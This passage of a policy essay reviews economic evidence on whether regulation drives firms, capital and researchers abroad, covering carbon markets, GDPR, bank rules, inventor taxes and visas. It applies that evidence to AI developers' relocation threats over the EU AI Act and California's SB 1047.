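The longest line of research concerns pollution. The pollution haven hypothesis holds that strict limits raise costs, so polluting production gradually moves to places with lax ones. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed two decades of studies in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* and concluded that strict rules can have adverse effects on trade, jobs and plant location in the short run, mainly in energy-intensive industries, but that these effects are small compared with general trends in production.

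One likely reason is that compliance is cheap. In 2005 American paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries spent about 1 percent of their revenue on it, and the average manufacturer spent 0.4 percent. Few companies would abandon a working factory to save so little.

Firms are also more likely to move to escape regulation when they don't have to go far. A study of new American factories in 1982 found that differences between states' environmental rules did not systematically influence where companies built. Within New York State, by contrast, counties that failed federal air-quality standards, and so faced tougher rules, attracted nearly 63 percent fewer relocating plants in the 1980s than counties that met them. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that nearby places differ less in other ways, so differences in regulation matter more. A company that moves one county over keeps its customers and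 many of its workers. By the same reasoning, a developer would leave California for Texas more readily than it would leave the United States for Ireland.

These studies often measure how strict a rule is by what firms report spending on pollution control. But only surviving firms answer the surveys, so the data leave out companies that shut down or left because of the rule.

### Where new money goes

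Some of the largest effects in this literature concern privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue for violations. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture-capital deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in EU start-ups fell by 26.1 percent relative to deals in American start-ups. The drop was about 31 percent for start-ups that relied heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals.

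Some founders may have gone to America, but others may have raised less money, found it later or never started a company, so the fall does not mean that a quarter of European start-ups left. The data also end less than a year after the law took effect, and the fall was steeper in the first six months than in the next six.

Another problem is that the comparison assumes European and American deals would have followed the same trend without the GDPR. American venture capital was booming, and a chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows US investors' monthly deals in American start-ups rising from about 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the law took effect, while their deals in EU start-ups fell from about 80 to 50. Europe would have lost ground on this measure even if its own deal count had held steady.

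*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) removes the effect of a general American boom by adding another comparison. It tests whether industries that use a lot of personal data did worse than other industries in Europe, and whether the same gap opened in the United States. Financing rounds with US investors and no EU investor still fell by 19.2 percent in the data-heavy European industries. This is good evidence that a rule can redirect new investment, especially from abroad, without any existing company moving.

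The EU's carbon market is another test case. Since 2005 the EU Emissions Trading System has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Smaller plants are exempt, so researchers can compare similar firms inside and outside the system. Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, compared German multinationals this way and estimated that the system had reduced their investment abroad by 0.2 percent on average. But the standard error was 0.16, which appears to be a proportion, meaning 16 percent. If so, the data can't rule out a rise or fall of around 30 percent, and the study doesn't show that the system had no effect.

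Koch and Basse Mama's results for smaller groups are more suggestive. A few regulated firms with little heavy equipment, which could presumably move more easily, increased their investment outside the EU by 52 percent, with a margin of error of 47 points. Oddly, these firms were not big polluters and were not in the industries the policy targeted. Regulated firms in general also had 28 percent more affiliates outside the EU than comparable firms, with a margin of error of 24 points. Koch and Basse Mama suspect that the firms were preparing to relocate later. In AI, such preparation would be hard to distinguish from ordinary hiring abroad.

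Later research on the carbon market is split. *What impact does European climate policy have on German foreign direct investment?* (2024), from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, notes that the price of a permit has at times reached €100 a tonne, but finds that high-emission and low-emission firms' foreign investment developed similarly in data from 2011 to 2014 and from 2019 to 2022. The paper doesn't rule out relocations if European carbon prices stay above those elsewhere. By contrast, *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* (2022) reports that polluting multinationals directed investment outside the carbon market during its stricter phase, from 2013 to 2020. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, also find that energy-intensive firms are more likely to place new capacity outside the market.

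The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. The Bundesbank measured a firm's total stock of foreign investment, which changes slowly, whereas the 2022 study covered individual investment projects. If a company kept its old German plant and built its next one in Turkey, the Bundesbank's totals would barely change for years.

### Work that moves inside a company

A multinational can respond to a rule without building anything, by producing more at a foreign site it already owns. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) looked for this in the emissions that 1,122 companies reported for each region between 2007 and 2014. It found no sign that the 261 companies subject to the EU carbon market had shifted emissions out of Europe, even to countries with lax rules. It concludes only that modest differences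 in carbon prices don't push production abroad.

*Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) did find a shift, using local emissions data matched to multinationals' African subsidiaries. When a group's European operations faced higher carbon prices, its African subsidiaries emitted more. The groups also invested less in Europe, while their worldwide investment stayed the same. Both studies could be right, because Africa is a small part of most multinationals' business and a shift visible at African sites might not show up in a company's global total.

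Banks have less to move than manufacturers do. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) tracked lending and other investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. The data classify banks by nationality, so an American bank's London branch still counts as American. The study therefore measures where banks sent money, not where they had their headquarters.

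On average, these foreign holdings grew by 2.9 percent a year. Other things being equal, growth was about 2.25 percentage points higher in the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than in the one with the most. Among 301 large banks, those from strict countries were also more likely to open a branch or subsidiary in a lenient one. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 cross-border takeovers between 1995 and 2012 and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than the countries of the banks they bought.

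Cause and effect are hard to separate because a government that sees foreign money arriving may rewrite its banking rules in response. Houston and colleagues concede that their statistical checks can't fully rule this out. They also based their scores for each country's strictness on only three surveys, using each one to cover four years.

They found that light regulation attracted much more money when the country was also rich and protected property and lenders' rights. A typical improvement in lenders' rights went with about 6 points more growth, a bigger effect than they report for any single banking rule. A developer would probably be just as choosy about where to train, since training requires reliable electricity and courts that enforce chip contracts, but it could settle for much less if it only wanted to upload a file.

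### Researchers and visas

Economists have also used taxes to measure how readily people move. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015) used patent records to follow 1.87 million inventors in eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000. Few ever moved abroad. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Makes an Inventor a Superstar?*, 0.6 percent of typical inventors did, compared with 4.6 percent of the top 1 percent, ranked by how often later patents cited their work.

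Akcigit and colleagues compared this top group with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year, who were less likely to pay the top rate of income tax. They estimated that when the share of income inventors keep after tax rises by 1 percent, the number of inventors rises by about 0.03 percent among those in their home country and about 1 percent among foreigners.

If a country raises its top tax rate from 40 to 46 percent, a star inventor keeps 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, which is 10 percent less. A country with 1,000 home-grown stars and 1,000 foreign ones would then lose about three home-grown stars and 100 foreign ones. According to the economists' 2016 summary of the research, the number of foreign inventors naturally changes more because a tax change in one country can affect inventors from every other country.

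Many of the foreign-born researchers at AI laboratories would fall into the group that hardly responds to tax, so the larger figure can't simply be applied to them. The patent records don't give nationality, so the economists treated the country where an inventor first appears as home. A Chinese student who came to California for a doctorate and filed her first patent there counts as American.

Inventors also cared less about a country's tax rate when their employer did much of its research there. This would make researchers at a company like Anthropic, whose work is concentrated in San Francisco, less likely to move abroad. However, the study covers only people who patent, and a ban on researchers' work might affect them differently from a tax increase, which leaves them free to do the same job.

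When visa limits keep a foreign worker out, the company has to decide whether to move the job abroad. Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied this for the H-1B visa by linking visa records to official data on American multinationals' foreign operations. She used the cut in the annual cap from 195,000 visas to 65,000 in the 2004 fiscal year, which hurt companies that relied on the programme much more than others. She also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008, which the government held because it had received so many applications, and in which some companies lost workers by chance.

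Companies that were refused more visas hired more people at their foreign affiliates, especially in Canada, India and China. Glennon estimates that multinationals added a little less than half a job abroad for each visa refused, and the most globalised companies added nearly one. Because lotteries decided who got the visas, this is unusually strong evidence that the refusals caused the hiring. But it covers only companies that could hire abroad, and they expanded their foreign offices without moving their headquarters.

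### What AI companies threatened and what they did

Companies predict relocation far more often than it shows up in the data. In surveys, European firms had been predicting an exodus ever since the carbon market began. But according to a notice on the German science news service idw about Koch and Basse Mama's study, the "alleged flood of relocations" had not appeared in official figures on foreign investment.

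In May 2023, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". The company announced an office in Dublin that September, and in July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Altman had threatened to give up European customers rather than to move the company.

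Several other executives did argue in open letters that the Act would lead companies to move their operations out of the EU, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). ActuIA, a French AI news site, reports that a survey from the same period covered 113 European start-ups and that the organisers shared the results with members of the European Parliament. The newsletter The AI Man, which seems to describe the same survey, reports that 16 percent were considering either stopping their AI work or relocating.

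That would be about 18 companies. The question also combined two very different decisions, and respondents had a reason to sound alarmed because lawmakers were still negotiating. Nobody appears to have checked how many of them later left.

Similar warnings came up in California in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to adopt safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. In August, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that leaving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

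Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, so nobody had to act on the warning. It is unclear how much talk of departures influenced him. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic are both still headquartered in San Francisco.

OpenAI's next dispute with California was over its plan to restructure its for-profit business. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving the state if officials blocked the plan. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave, and the talk of leaving may have been a bargaining tactic. The following month the attorney general, Rob Bonta, allowed the restructuring and announced that OpenAI had committed to stay in California.

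Meta went further than OpenAI, though it didn't relocate either. In 2024 it complained that European regulation was unpredictable, and in September it published the weights of its Llama 3.2 vision models under a licence that gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there.

There is very little systematic evidence about AI companies as a group. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund study, measured how share prices reacted when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Shares in companies that combined a large EU presence with fast hiring in AI did better than others. Investors apparently thought that experience with European regulators would become an advantage, which would be a reason to stay. But the study covers only listed companies in the days around the proposal, long before anyone had to comply, so it can't show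 where start-up founders chose to incorporate or what a frontier developer would do under a ban.

### Why the averages may mislead for AI

The rules in these studies mostly add a cost. A steelmaker can buy carbon permits and an inventor can pay a higher tax, and both can carry on as before. A ban on publishing weights would not let developers pay and continue. It would barely affect Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret, but it would forbid the main activity of a company built on open models, so an average effect would not describe either company.

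Governments also tend to write gentler rules for industries they are afraid of losing. Dechezleprêtre and Sato warn that officials may exempt important exporters from environmental rules. When that happens, researchers find that regulated firms stay, partly because the firms most likely to leave were exempt. California's SB 1047 was vetoed, so there is no data on whether it would have made AI developers move.

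The industries that economists have studied also own different kinds of assets from AI developers. Dechezleprêtre and Sato point out that an average across all sectors understates the effect of regulation on "footloose" industries, which can move easily. It is hard to say how footloose a frontier AI developer is, because its weights are far easier to move than its computers or cloud contracts.

The small number of AI developers also makes the risk of their leaving hard to estimate. If ten developers faced a strict control and each had an independent one-in-four chance of leaving, all ten would still stay about 6 percent of the time. So even if all ten stayed, that wouldn't show whether the risk was negligible or fairly serious.

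Even if each company is unlikely to leave, the chance that at least one does can be high. If each of the ten has a 2 percent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaves is 18 percent in the first year and 64 percent over five years. A tax authority that loses one of ten similarly sized companies loses roughly a tenth of the revenue, but if a government is trying to keep frontier weights private, a single company that leaves and publishes its weights makes them available to everyone.
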